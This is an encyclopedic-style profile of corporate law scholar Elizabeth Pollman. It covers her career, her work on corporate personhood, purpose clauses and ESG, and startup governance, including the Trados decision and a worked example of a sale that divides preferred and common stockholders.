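# Elizabeth Pollman: career, corporate law scholarship and the governance of AI companies

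## Education, law practice and academic career

Elizabeth Pollman, a scholar of corporate law, holds the Perry Golkin chair at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School and co-directs Penn's Institute for Law and Economics. She writes about corporations' rights and purpose, and about who controls startups funded by venture capital. More people became interested in these questions when AI developers, including OpenAI, the best known, tried to legally bind themselves to a mission other than profit.

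### From Stanford to Penn

Pollman earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Stanford in 1999. According to Loyola Law School's *New Faculty Profile*, she then worked at a newspaper startup and on an anthropology publication before entering Stanford Law School. She graduated in 2005 as a member of the Order of the Coif, an honor society for law graduates near the top of their class. As a student, she was a teaching assistant for Michael Klausner's course on corporations, according to *Elizabeth Pollman*, her entry in Justia's online directory of lawyers.

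She clerked for Judge Raymond C. Fisher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. (A law clerk researches cases for a judge and helps draft opinions.) She was also an associate at Latham & Watkins, a large law firm, in its Silicon Valley and Los Angeles offices. The Justia entry dates her work at the firm to 2005–2007 but gives no dates for the clerkship. Rotman School of Management's *Elizabeth Pollman* describes her practice as a mix of transactional work, such as negotiating deals, and business litigation.

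In 2009 she moved to Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance as a fellow and began to publish. bepress' *About Elizabeth Pollman* lists three early pieces. "Citizens Not United" (2009), in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition, dealt with stockholders' lack of voluntary involvement in corporate political speech. "Reconceiving Corporate Personhood" appeared in the *Utah Law Review* in 2011, and "Information Issues on Wall Street 2.0" in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2012. By then Pollman was also studying whether corporations have a constitutional right to privacy, and how new trading platforms for private companies' shares affect the line between private and public companies. She was working on both recurring subjects of her later work, the legal status of corporations and the governance of young private ones, before or around the time she took her first permanent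 teaching post.

Loyola Law School, Los Angeles, hired Pollman as an associate professor for the 2012–13 academic year to teach Business Associations, the general course on partnerships and companies. Loyola quoted her at the time as saying, "I like to use examples and real-world problems." She became a full professor there and held visiting posts at the University of Sydney, at Berkeley and, in the fall of 2018, at Penn.

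Pollman's permanent post at Penn began in January 2020, according to the Rotman biography. Penn Carey Law's *Law School adds new faculty for 2020-21* lists her as having come from Loyola "in 2019" and "joined faculty in 2020". The likeliest explanation is that Penn hired her in 2019 and the job began in the new year. She also became a co-director of the Institute for Law & Economics that January. Justia gives the same date, and in the Institute's *Annual Report 2019–20*, signed in June 2020, the chairs of the advisory board wrote that she had joined the sitting directors that month.

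### The Institute for Law and Economics

The institute is a joint research center of Penn's law school, economics department and business school, the Wharton School. The law firm Young Conaway gave the institute's founding year as 1980 in a 2023 press release, *Norman M. Powell Selected as Executive Director of the Institute for Law*, but the law school's dean wrote in the 2019–20 report that it dated from the mid-1980s.

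The institute mainly holds events. At its corporate roundtables, scholars present papers and panels discuss current disputes before an audience of judges, executives, practicing lawyers and policymakers. The roundtables are off the record by long-standing policy. The institute also hosts public lectures, an annual law and finance conference with New York University, and a workshop where senior scholars and practitioners comment on junior professors' unfinished papers. It has compiled an oral history of the landmark Delaware corporate cases since 1967, with interviews of the people who took part in them.

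The co-directors plan these programs, recruit the speakers and often moderate. In the fall of 2020, according to the Institute for Law & Economics' *ILE Annual Report 2020-2021*, Pollman interviewed Scott Kupor, a managing director of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about the state of venture investing. In May 2021, she and Jill Fisch, then a fellow co-director, ran a panel on technology mergers whose members included a Federal Trade Commissioner and a senior counsel at Google. At the December 2024 roundtable, she moderated one session on mergers and shareholder litigation and shared another, on public and private markets, with Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

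Pollman arrived as the leadership of the Institute for Law & Economics was changing. Michael Wachter, who had directed the institute since its early years, and William Bratton both retired in 2020, which left Fisch and Pollman in charge. Lisa Fairfax joined from George Washington University as a co-director in 2021. By June 2025, the signers of the directors' message in the institute's *ILE Annual Report 2024-2025* were Fairfax and Pollman.

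Corporations, law firms, investment banks and individuals pay for all this, and many of them sit on the advisory board and help plan the programs. Pollman's professorship is named after one board member, Perry Golkin. The arrangement gives a corporate law scholar unusually close contact with the lawyers who draft companies' governing documents and the judges who interpret them. It also means much of the discussion takes place among insiders, in sessions that leave no public record.

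### Books, teaching and rankings

Pollman's chair seems to be recent. The institute's June 2025 report still listed her as "Professor of Law", though it gave Fairfax's fuller title. The named professorship appears on Penn Carey Law's *Faculty Awards* page, which covers honors from 2025. That page also names two of her books. She co-authored *Business Organizations: A Contemporary Approach*, a casebook (a textbook built around court decisions) whose fourth edition came out in 2023, and edited the *Research Handbook on Corporate Purpose and Personhood* (2021) with Robert B. Thompson.

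She serves on the American Bar Association's Corporate Laws Committee, according to her biography at ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers. The committee writes and revises the Model Business Corporation Act, which most American states, though not Delaware, have used as a template for their own corporate statutes.

Students chose Pollman for both of her teaching awards at Penn. The 2021 class of the LLM program, a one-year master's degree taken mostly by lawyers trained abroad, voted for her after a year in which she taught Corporations, Mergers & Acquisitions and Corporate Governance, according to Penn Almanac's *Law School 2021 Teaching Excellence Awards*. The following year, students graduating with a JD, the standard American law degree, voted to give her the Harvey Levin Memorial Teaching Award, according to Penn Almanac's *Carey Law School Teaching Awards*. The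 course aggregator Coursalytics also lists a 2014 prize from Loyola on its page *Elizabeth Pollman*.

Every year, professors of corporate and securities law choose the ten best articles of the previous year in a poll run by the periodical *Corporate Practice Commentator*. For 2024, they chose from more than 300 articles, and one of the ten was Pollman's "The Making and Meaning of ESG", about the term investors use for environmental, social and governance factors. It was her eighth listing; the first was in 2017.

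Librarians at George Mason University rank legal scholars by how often law reviews cite their recent articles. Their 2024 ranking covered articles published from 2018 to 2020 and put Pollman 44th among American legal scholars. When they adjusted for co-authorship, she moved up to 23rd, which means that shared articles contributed less to her total than to those of many people ranked above her. She was in the top ten in the 2025 ranking, which covered articles from 2019 to 2021, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Seven Penn Carey Law professors ranked among nation’s 100 most cited legal* (2026).

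The two rankings share two of their three years of articles, so the climb of more than thirty places in a year could result from one strong year replacing a weak one in the count. Citations also don't necessarily indicate agreement, since law professors cite the articles they attack as well as the ones they rely on. Together, the two measures are good evidence that people in the field read Pollman's work and think well of it, but not that she is right on any disputed point.

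### Basic concepts of corporate law

A corporation is a legal entity separate from the people who found it, own it or work for it. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it carries on after its founders leave. Its debts are its own, so if it fails, the shareholders ordinarily lose only what they invested.

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter, called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, with a state government. The charter states the company's name, the kinds of shares it may issue and its purpose. Most business charters define the purpose as any lawful activity, so the company can enter a new industry without amending its charter. Founders may choose a narrower purpose, and they may give certain shares special voting rights. Amending the charter normally requires the board to propose the change and the shareholders to approve it. A promise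 in the charter is therefore harder to drop than one in a press release, though people with enough votes can still remove it.

The board of directors has legal authority over the business. In practice it appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and leaves daily management to the executives. Shareholders have a claim on whatever value remains after the company has paid everyone else. They elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters such as mergers, but they cannot order the board to build or cancel a particular product. Their main power is to replace the directors, which a shareholder with a majority of the votes can usually do.

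Directors owe the corporation two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and not their own. Judges treat the two very differently. Suppose a board studies and approves a $50 million research project, which then fails. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess informed decisions that directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. If most of the directors secretly owned the supplier that received the money, the court would examine the decision much more closely and could make them prove that the deal was fair.

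A shareholder often brings such a case as a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the corporation's behalf against its own directors or officers. Employees, customers and the general public ordinarily have no right to bring one, however much a decision hurts them. Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's main business court, said in a lecture at Penn in October 2024 that the framework for these suits was "constructed piecemeal, over many decades, and calls out for re-design", according to the Institute for Law & Economics.

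Delaware comes up often in this field because an American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have chosen Delaware, as have most startups that raise venture capital. Delaware offers them a flexible statute, many precedents, and the Court of Chancery, where judges who specialize in corporate disputes decide cases without a jury. A single Delaware judge may therefore decide a dispute over control of a company in San Francisco, subject to appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

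A nonprofit corporation has a charter and a board but no owners. It may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purposes and may not pay it out to the people who control it. Since a charitable nonprofit has no shareholders to sue directors who stray from its purposes, that job falls mainly to the state attorney general, who has many other charities to watch. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself to raise capital, but it can own a for-profit company and appoint that company's board.

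A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that has shareholders and can raise money from investors in the usual way. Delaware has offered the form since 2013. The charter must name a specific public benefit, and the directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company those who sue must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares. PBC status is easily confused with "B Corp" certification, which a private organization, B Lab, awards to companies that meet its standards, but a company can have either without the other.

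## What a corporation is and what it is for

The law treats a company as a person so that it can own property and sue in its own name, and almost nobody objects to that. Corporations' constitutional rights are more disputed. The Constitution never mentions corporations, but the Supreme Court has given them some of the rights that people have, such as due process and protection from unreasonable searches, and withheld others, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood*, Pollman (2011) concluded that calling a corporation a person cannot explain that pattern.

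### What the word "person" settles

The early cases were about property and contracts. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a private college's charter because the charter was a contract with the state. Chief Justice John Marshall described the corporation as "an artificial being", but the ruling protected the people who had given the college money. Pollman finds that other cases of the period reflect the same concern that people should not lose the Constitution's protection for their property because they hold it through a corporation. The Court later recognized corporate rights involving searches, trials, advertising and political spending, without settling on a test for which rights corporations have.

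Supreme Court justices have moved among several theories of what a corporation is. The concession theory treats a corporation as a creation of the state, so the state may limit it. This made sense when legislatures granted charters one at a time, but today anyone can incorporate by filing a form. The aggregate theory treats the corporation as its shareholders acting together. This explains why a corporation would have rights, but it fits badly with a listed company whose thousands of shareholders come and go and do not run it. The real entity theory treats the corporation as an organization in its own right, distinct from both the state and its shareholders. Pollman thinks this comes closest to how most people picture a big company, but she doesn't think it justifies giving the company a person's rights. Even individual justices have switched theories. Justice Lewis Powell called the concession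 theory "an extreme position" in 1978, then relied on it in 1987 to uphold a state law against takeovers.

Pollman argues that personhood establishes only that a corporation can hold rights. Whether it should hold a particular right depends on the right's purpose and on whether giving it to the corporation serves that purpose for the people involved. The privilege against self-incrimination, for example, spares an accused person the choice between confessing, lying under oath and being punished for silence. Pollman thinks the Supreme Court may well have been correct to deny most corporations this privilege, but she faults the justices for never explaining why.

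She also discusses a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen. In it, an ordinary company grows, goes public, buys back all its own shares and turns every decision over to computers, so that no human owns it or works there. Dan-Cohen supposed that the law would go on treating it much as before. For Pollman, the story illustrates the problem judges face whenever they cannot say which human interests a corporate right protects.

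Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein took a rival approach in *The Corporation and the Constitution* (1995), arguing that a corporation is a web of private contracts and that the Constitution should shield it from government interference as it shields other contracts. Pollman replies that they never say who belongs to the web, which might include employees and customers, or which rights are too personal for a company to hold. She acknowledges that her own approach has similar gaps. Judges disagree about what the First Amendment is for, and corporate law has no agreed answer on whose interests a corporation represents.

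### Rights that come from people

In *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (2015), Margaret Blair, then a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Pollman tried to make the approach more definite. They reviewed two centuries of Supreme Court decisions and argued that the Court had never given a corporation constitutional rights for its own sake. Some rights protected the people behind the corporation, and Blair and Pollman call these derivative. Others, which they call instrumental, protected people outside it, such as voters who might want to hear what a company knows.

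The derivative reasoning goes back to 1809, when the Court looked at the citizenship of the first Bank of the United States' shareholders to decide whether the bank could sue in federal court. At the time, most corporations resembled associations of identifiable people. By about 1910 there were many large companies with professional managers and thousands of passive investors, but the justices kept describing corporations as associations.

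According to Blair and Pollman, this led the Court to err in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United was a nonprofit that had made a film attacking a candidate. Its supporters had joined for political advocacy, so Blair and Pollman agree that it had a right to speak on their behalf. But they object that the Court gave every corporation the same freedom to spend on elections.

They would require a court to identify the people from whom a derivative right comes, and to find that those people associated for purposes related to the right. If a corporation can't meet these conditions, it may still have an instrumental right, but a weaker one that leaves more room for regulation. A group called "Littleton Neighbors Voting No" spent $170,000 on a local ballot measure in Colorado, and all of its money came from Wal-Mart, which wanted to build a store. If the law protects such spending because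 voters benefit from the information, it can also require the group to tell them who is paying.

### A family bakery and a listed company

Suppose two corporations want to pay for election advertisements. One is a bakery that five siblings own and run, and the other is Coca-Cola, Blair and Pollman's own example of a large listed company.

Coca-Cola has hundreds of thousands of constantly changing shareholders, many of them other corporations. No one could list the people whose political views the company expresses, and shareholders did not invest to express their politics. So the company has no derivative right. It might have an instrumental right on subjects it knows well, such as water rights or international trade, but Blair and Pollman doubt that voters would learn much from its views on veterans' benefits.

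Shareholders may also object to how a company spends their money, as Pollman (2009) discussed in *Citizens Not United*. The Supreme Court had said in 1978 that shareholders who disliked a company's politics could sell their shares, vote or sue. Pollman answered that selling does not undo past spending, that most shareholder proposals fail and those that pass seldom bind the directors, and that the business judgment rule would defeat most lawsuits. Many investors would not know about the spending. Nearly half of American households owned stock by 2009, up from less than a fifth in the early 1980s, and 90 percent of those owned mutual funds, which choose the companies for them. Three months after the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition reissued the essay, the Court removed the limits on corporate election spending that Pollman had wanted it to keep.

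The bakery is a harder case, because a court could easily identify the five siblings, but they went into business to sell bread. A strict reading of the 2015 test would deny the bakery a derivative right to fund campaign advertisements, so the siblings would have to pay for them personally. But if all five agree to the advertisements, nobody's money goes to a cause they oppose, and the 2009 essay's concern doesn't apply. Pollman's two arguments can therefore conflict for small firms, since one depends on the owners' consent and the other on their reason for incorporating.

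In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), five members of a Christian family controlled a chain of craft stores with more than 13,000 employees and objected on religious grounds to covering some contraceptives in its health plan. The Supreme Court ruled for the company under a federal statute on religious freedom. Blair and Pollman object that the Court never explained why the owners' beliefs counted and the employees' did not. They want judges to be more cautious when people inside a company have conflicting interests, since the owners keep their individual rights in any case. This criticism seems fair, but Blair and Pollman leave open how to decide whose interests count. They suggest deciding this separately for each right.

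The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether corporations have a constitutional right to privacy, and *A Corporate Right to Privacy* (Pollman 2014) argues that most should not. The paper considers each group of people connected with a listed company. Shareholders have an economic stake and reveal almost nothing personal by holding stock. Executives have more privacy at stake, as when Apple's investors wanted to know about Steve Jobs's health, but they take their jobs knowing that they will be public figures. Employees often want protection from the company itself. Customers sometimes need the company to protect their privacy. Google resisted a government demand for its users' searches, and Amazon went to court to keep North Carolina from learning what its customers had bought. Pollman thinks such cases might justify a narrow instrumental protection, but not a general right.

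The bakery's files could reveal the siblings' finances, their church and their political friends. Pollman thinks a family firm like this, or a small religious or political nonprofit, could have a claim in some circumstances. She doesn't expect many such cases, because most claims could rest instead on freedom of association or the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Eric Orts and Amy Sepinwall replied directly to Pollman in *Privacy and Organizational Persons*, arguing that organizations may hold "primary" rights of their own as well as "secondary" rights that protect their members. On this view, Coca-Cola might have a claim to keep its internal deliberations confidential even if no individual employee or shareholder had one. They would let courts develop the law case by case, with no initial presumption against privacy rights for organizations. Descheemaeker considers tort law, which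 covers private claims for injury, in *Legal Persons and the Right to Privacy*. He argues that a corporation can have an interest in keeping information private, so logic would seem to require a matching right. He takes the law's reluctance to grant one to suggest that it does not really regard corporations as persons.

Pollman's earlier work contains an answer to Orts and Sepinwall, which is that organizations have no constitutional rights apart from those of the people in them. Orts and Sepinwall reject that premise. In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests, since Pollman also opposes a flat ban on corporate privacy rights. They differ mainly over who has to justify an exception.

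Buccola (2015) raises the more practical problem that people will choose wasteful structures if the law favors one kind of organization over another, so critics of corporate rights need to show that their distinctions justify this waste. Blair and Pollman partly avoid the problem because their test depends on who associated and why, regardless of legal form, though the siblings would still have a reason to stay small.

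Other corporate law scholars agree with Pollman about large companies. Macey and Strine (2020) argue that investors' shared political or philosophical views cannot rationally explain why corporations are created. However, Pollman credits the protection of corporate property with making large, long-term investment possible, and she does not want to abolish corporate rights. Gindis and Singer, in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*, also want a principled way to put human beings ahead of corporations without making corporations less useful.

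### The purpose clause

If a corporation's rights depend on why people formed it, its charter is the natural place to look for the reason. Every charter has to state a purpose, and *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) traces that requirement from the early republic to the present.

At first, a legislature granted each charter separately, often for a bridge, a turnpike or a bank, and the charter specified what the company could do. Of the 317 business corporations that American states chartered from 1780 to 1801, fewer than 4 percent were for general business. An 1832 legal treatise said that public benefit was sufficient reason for granting corporate privileges. But *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) cites the historian Eric Hilt's finding that some of these early companies were manufacturers rather than public works.

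Courts could enforce these limits under a doctrine called *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", by refusing to uphold a contract that fell outside the company's stated purposes. A company chartered to run a ferry could not safely open a hotel. But people came to see special charters as favors for the well connected, and by the 1850s many states had passed general laws that let founders incorporate without asking the legislature. By the end of the century, founders could usually form a corporation for any lawful business. Courts also became more willing to infer powers that a charter did not mention. Companies increasingly expressed their missions through private documents and brands rather than their charters.

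Pollman argues that the clause still matters, even in its broadest form, because a charter that permits any lawful business does not permit unlawful business. If directors knowingly have the company break the law because the profits will exceed the fines, they are acting outside its stated purpose, and a court can find that they breached their duty of good faith. The business judgment rule won't protect them. Pollman also thinks the clause is useful for benefit corporations, whose founders can use it to commit themselves to a social goal and tell investors about it in advance.

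Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *Should Corporations have a Purpose?*, agree that a stated purpose can help a company commit itself to policies at the core of its business. But they see it as a voluntary tool for the company's participants, not as a way for the government to promote particular public policies. Pollman puts more emphasis on the state's role, since the state still issues the charter and requires a purpose in it.

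The history supports her claim that purpose clauses can bind a company. Early clauses were strict because legislatures wrote them and courts enforced them against the company. But founders now write the clause, so it is likely to hold only while the people with the votes want it to, unless the founders have given someone else the power to block a change.

### Why companies favor shareholders

A broad purpose clause leaves directors free to consider employees, customers and the public. Listed American companies nevertheless put shareholders first. In "The Corporate Governance Machine" (2021), Pollman and Dorothy Lund, another corporate law scholar, attributed this to the combined pressure of law, markets and culture rather than to any single rule.

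Corporate law gives shareholders, and usually nobody else, the power to elect directors and to sue them. Securities law requires companies to disclose what investors need to know. Large investment funds vote the shares they manage, often after consulting proxy advisers, who recommend how to vote. Stock exchanges and ratings firms also set their own standards for "good governance", which largely means making managers answerable to shareholders. Business schools and the financial press teach managers to judge themselves by the same standard.

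Suppose a chief executive wants to raise wages well above the market rate and accept lower profits. The law probably allows it, particularly if the executive can give a long-term business reason. But the share price may fall, and a hedge fund may then buy a stake and propose new directors, with support from a proxy adviser. Most executives can foresee this, so they either drop the plan or justify it as good for shareholders.

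The theory also helps explain what happened to efforts to change companies. Lund and Pollman argue that corporate social responsibility turned into ESG, which its supporters promoted as a way to protect investors' returns. Companies with wider aims got a separate legal form, the benefit corporation, while ordinary corporations changed little. If the theory is right, changing one part of the system will have little effect, because the other parts will keep pushing companies to put shareholders first.

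"Corporate Purpose", a later chapter by the same authors, separates the question of what a particular company is for from the question of whether one norm governs all business corporations. *The Duality of Corporate Purpose*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that founders may write a broad or narrow purpose for their company and may choose a legal form that allows or even requires directors to consider groups other than shareholders. The general norm can still override the aims of founders who don't use those options. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense that the controlling shareholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge reasoned that they had chosen an ordinary for-profit corporation and owed its stockholders the duties that come with that form.

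The two sides may also be asking different questions. According to Legal History Blog's *Tsuk Mitchell on the Corporate Purpose Doctrine* (2019), Dalia Tsuk Mitchell traces the social-responsibility view to a tradition concerned with corporations' power over society, and the shareholder view to an economic and financial tradition.

### The case against serving everyone

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in "The End of History for Corporate Law" (2001) that society as a whole does best when managers pursue shareholders' interests. Defenders of this view, known as shareholder primacy, do not usually claim that shareholders matter more than other people. They argue that workers and lenders can protect themselves by contract, and that governments can tax and regulate. Shareholders are paid last, so they have the most reason to want the business run well. Defenders also argue that a manager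 who must serve several groups can excuse almost any failure by saying that it helped one of them.

On this view, the pressures that Lund and Pollman describe arose because they work. Their evidence cannot rule that out, because it shows how shareholder primacy sustains itself, and a system can do that whether or not it is good for society. But defenders of shareholder primacy have to assume that contracts and regulation protect everyone other than shareholders, and companies spend heavily to influence regulation.

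Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita criticized the alternative to shareholder primacy in "The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance" (2020). They argued that stakeholder governance is no different from shareholder primacy if directors help employees only when doing so benefits shareholders. If directors are instead to give employees' interests independent weight, someone must decide how much, and directors have little reason to follow through because shareholders elect them and their pay often depends on the share price. In 2019, the chief executives of 181 large companies had signed a Business Roundtable statement committing themselves to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved signing it, and only one of the 48 that answered said its board had.

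They and Kobi Kastiel then studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity firms in states whose laws allowed directors to consider stakeholders in a sale. The directors bargained for higher prices for shareholders, and often for benefits for executives and themselves, but obtained very little for employees or other stakeholders. This is strong evidence that merely allowing directors to consider stakeholders changes little. It is weaker evidence about the effect of an enforceable duty, because these laws created none.

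Blair and the late Lynn Stout offered the best-known theory on the other side in 1999, arguing that a board's job is to mediate among everyone who contributes to the company. An engineer who spends ten years learning one firm's systems has skills that may be worth much less elsewhere, and might not make that investment if shareholders could take all the gains. An independent board can reassure the engineer. But the private equity study makes it doubtful that boards protect employees in this way when a company is for sale, which is when employees may need it most. Lund and Pollman's theory would also predict the study's results. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that people who want to protect workers or the environment should seek laws that do so directly, and worry that corporate promises will reduce the pressure for such laws.

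### How ESG came to mean so many things

Pollman's "The Making and Meaning of ESG" (2024) examines the most successful of the recent labels. The term came out of a 2004 United Nations project with large financial institutions, and its creators never defined it precisely. Some wanted investors to notice risks that ordinary accounts left out, such as a factory's exposure to new pollution rules. Others hoped investors would make companies behave better. People have since used "ESG" in both senses, and its opponents use it for what they see as left-wing politics in business.

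Pollman argues that this flexibility helped the term spread. A pension fund worried about returns and a campaigner worried about the climate could both support it, and its meaning could change as their concerns did. But the same flexibility made it hard to tell whether ESG works. Researchers who ask whether it raises profits may be measuring different things, and ratings firms can score the same company differently. ESG's parts can also conflict. Closing a coal plant cuts emissions but puts its workers out of a job, and a combined score hides that trade-off. Critics add that a vague label makes it easier for companies to exaggerate their good deeds.

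A defender of the term "ESG" could answer that a precise definition would have broken up the coalition before it achieved anything, and that regulators can define each measure when they need it. That may be true of emissions, which companies can count in tons. It is less convincing for the "social" part, where people disagree about what a company should do.

Seymour's *Corporate Politics* (2023) connects the fight over ESG with *Citizens United*. He argues that the Court now sees companies as places where people with different interests debate and arrive at shared values, whereas it once paid more attention to executives' power to dominate the discussion. An ESG policy expresses those shared values on the current view, but on the older one it may express only what executives want. Pollman raised a similar concern in 2009 about whose views a company's political spending represents.

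## How startups and technology companies are governed

Shareholder primacy gives directors clear guidance only when shareholders want roughly the same thing, but shareholders in venture-backed companies often have different goals. In *Startup Governance*, Pollman (2019) argued that corporate law and theory had paid too little attention to these differences.

### Founders, investors and employees

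The usual theory of corporate governance goes back to a 1976 paper by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. It treats shareholders as principals and managers as their agents, who may shirk or serve themselves unless someone watches them. This theory fits a listed company whose thousands of shareholders have never met the chief executive. But it assumes that all shareholders have the same interests, and it treats directors and executives as a single group.

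In a startup, the founders usually begin with all the common stock. Venture capital funds then buy preferred stock and negotiate for seats on the board. Employees take part of their pay in options, which let them buy common stock later at a fixed price. A venture capitalist on the board supervises the founder, but may have competed with other investors for the founder's approval. The venture capitalist owes duties to the startup as a director and to the fund's investors as a fund manager. Those investors usually expect their money back within about ten years.

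Some of the resulting conflicts are vertical, between people at different levels of the company. For instance, boards often replace founders. In a survey of 212 startups by the entrepreneurship scholar Noam Wasserman, only half of the founders were still chief executive by the third year. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but that board belonged to a nonprofit. Other conflicts are horizontal, between shareholders. Scholars had mostly studied disputes between preferred and common stockholders. Pollman adds that common stockholders also have disputes with one another. When a large company buys a struggling startup mainly to hire its engineers, the engineers and the buyer may want to divide the money in a way that leaves less for everyone else.

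Uber had both kinds of conflict. In 2017 the venture firm Benchmark, an early investor with a board seat, sued Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and former chief executive. It accused him of hiding mismanagement while obtaining the right to fill three new board seats. The settlement came with a multibillion-dollar investment from SoftBank, which let Benchmark sell some of its shares. It also left Uber with a large new investor and a board of seventeen, with more directors who might disagree.

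Pollman argues that such conflicts tend to multiply as a startup ages. A lone founder has no one to disagree with, but startups typically raise money every 12 to 24 months, and each round usually creates a new class of stock with its own price and terms. A study of 116 private companies valued at $1 billion or more found an average of eight classes. An investor who paid $2 a share may welcome a public offering at $18, while one who paid $20 would rather wait. Employees also hold options with different prices and dates.

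Going public simplifies a company's ownership structure and lets employees and early investors sell their shares. Pollman adds this to the usual explanations for going public, such as access to capital. It may be one reason why Spotify and Slack listed their shares without raising new money.

### A sale that divides the shareholders

Suppose investors paid $50 million for preferred stock. If someone buys the company, the investors can take either their $50 million back or 40 percent of the proceeds. The board has an offer of $60 million. If it refuses, there is a 30 percent chance that the company will later sell for $300 million and a 70 percent chance that it will be worth nothing.

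At $60 million, 40 percent is only $24 million, so the investors take their $50 million instead and leave $10 million for the common stockholders. At $300 million, the investors choose the percentage and receive $120 million, leaving $180 million for the common stockholders. Multiplying the $10 million and the $180 million by 30 percent each and adding the results gives the average value of waiting.

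| | Sell now | Wait, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $50 million | $36 million |
| Common stockholders | $10 million | $54 million |
| Total | $60 million | $90 million |

The investors want to sell because waiting puts their $50 million at risk for less than half of the gains. The common stockholders want to wait because they have only $10 million to lose. On these averages, waiting is worthwhile for the investors only if the chance of success is above about 42 percent, while for the common stockholders the threshold is about 6 percent. The break-even point for everyone combined is 20 percent.

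Founders and investors don't always choose the option with the highest average payoff. A founder with half the common stock might prefer a certain $5 million to a 30 percent chance of $90 million, and Pollman notes that founders sometimes push for early sales for this reason. Venture funds rely on a few enormous successes, so they may also want to stop spending time on a company that looks merely decent.

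Waiting is worth $30 million more in total than selling, so the two sides could in theory make a deal. If the common stockholders raised the investors' share from 40 to 56 percent, waiting would be worth slightly more than $50 million to the investors and almost $40 million to the common stockholders. But it would be simpler for the investors to pay the managers to support a sale. A chief executive with a tenth of the common stock would get $1 million from the sale, compared with an average of $5.4 million from waiting. A $5 million bonus would make the sale more attractive to the chief executive and still leave the investors with $45 million. The other common stockholders would get nothing for losing the chance of a larger payout.

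Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried found that in 45 percent of the venture-backed startup sales they studied, the venture capitalists gave up part of the price to win the entrepreneurial team's agreement. The amount they gave up averaged 9 percent of the deal's value. It went to all the common stockholders in some sales and only to the founders and executives in others.

### What Trados asked of the board

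A similar sale led to *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision. Trados made translation software. Its revenue more than doubled between 1999 and 2003, but it was still losing money, and its venture investors didn't expect a large return. The board promised managers a share of the price if they arranged a sale, even one that paid the common stockholders nothing.

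In 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The managers received $7.8 million under their plan, and the preferred stockholders got the other $52.2 million, less than the $57.9 million they were owed. Without the plan, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million.

One of them sued. Laster held that directors must respect the preferred stockholders' contractual rights but otherwise try to maximize the company's value for the common stockholders, who have a claim on whatever is left. The preferred stockholders could not have demanded their money without a sale, so the board could choose whether to sell and owed the common stockholders a duty in making that choice.

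Six of the seven directors had conflicts. They included two executives who got payments and jobs from the deal, and three fund managers whose funds held preferred stock. The directors therefore lost the protection of the business judgment rule and had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Their process was poor because they had not understood that they were supposed to look after the common stockholders. They still won, because Laster found that Trados had no realistic prospect of growing enough to give the common stock any value, so zero was a fair price for it.

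The board in the $60 million example would have a harder time. The company's common stock is worth $54 million on average if the company carries on, and a board full of conflicted directors would struggle to show that $10 million was fair. But the ruling does not require directors to keep a company going whenever it has a small chance of success. If they reasonably put that chance at 3 percent, selling would be better for the common stockholders too. Nobody knows the real odds, though, and the directors may have to defend their estimate years later. The venture capitalist Scott Kupor has warned that another court could easily reach a different view of a fair price.

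Pollman thinks the decision misunderstands startups. In her view, common stockholders are not a united group, and preferred stockholders help run the company and hope to share in its success, so they are not much like lenders. Preferred stockholders also accept shared control of the board because no contract can cover everything that might happen. She thinks directors should owe their duty to the corporation itself, because its value best reflects the interests of all the participants.

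If the chance of success is 30 percent, the board should wait under both rules. At 15 percent, waiting would be worth an average of $45 million in total, less than the $60 million sale, but the common stockholders would expect $27 million from waiting and only $10 million from the sale. The board should then sell under Pollman's rule but wait under Trados, even though waiting loses $15 million of value on average.

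Other scholars had proposed that directors maximize the combined value of preferred and common stock, and Laster rejected the idea in a footnote. He asked why directors should count the contract rights of preferred stockholders but not those of creditors, employees or customers. He also thought the test would make directors less accountable. Pollman's description of investors' role in running startups partly answers his question, because ordinary lenders don't usually sit on the board. But it doesn't make the combined value easier for a judge to estimate. Her concern that Trados might discourage venture investment has limited support so far. Abraham Cable found that Silicon Valley lawyers reported only modest effects on their practice.

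### Can investors protect themselves by contract?

Venture investors have lawyers and bargaining power, so perhaps they can settle these questions in advance. The law gives them broad freedom to do so. Jill Fisch's *Stealth Governance* (2022) notes that courts have accepted custom governance terms and that many commentators think these encourage innovation.

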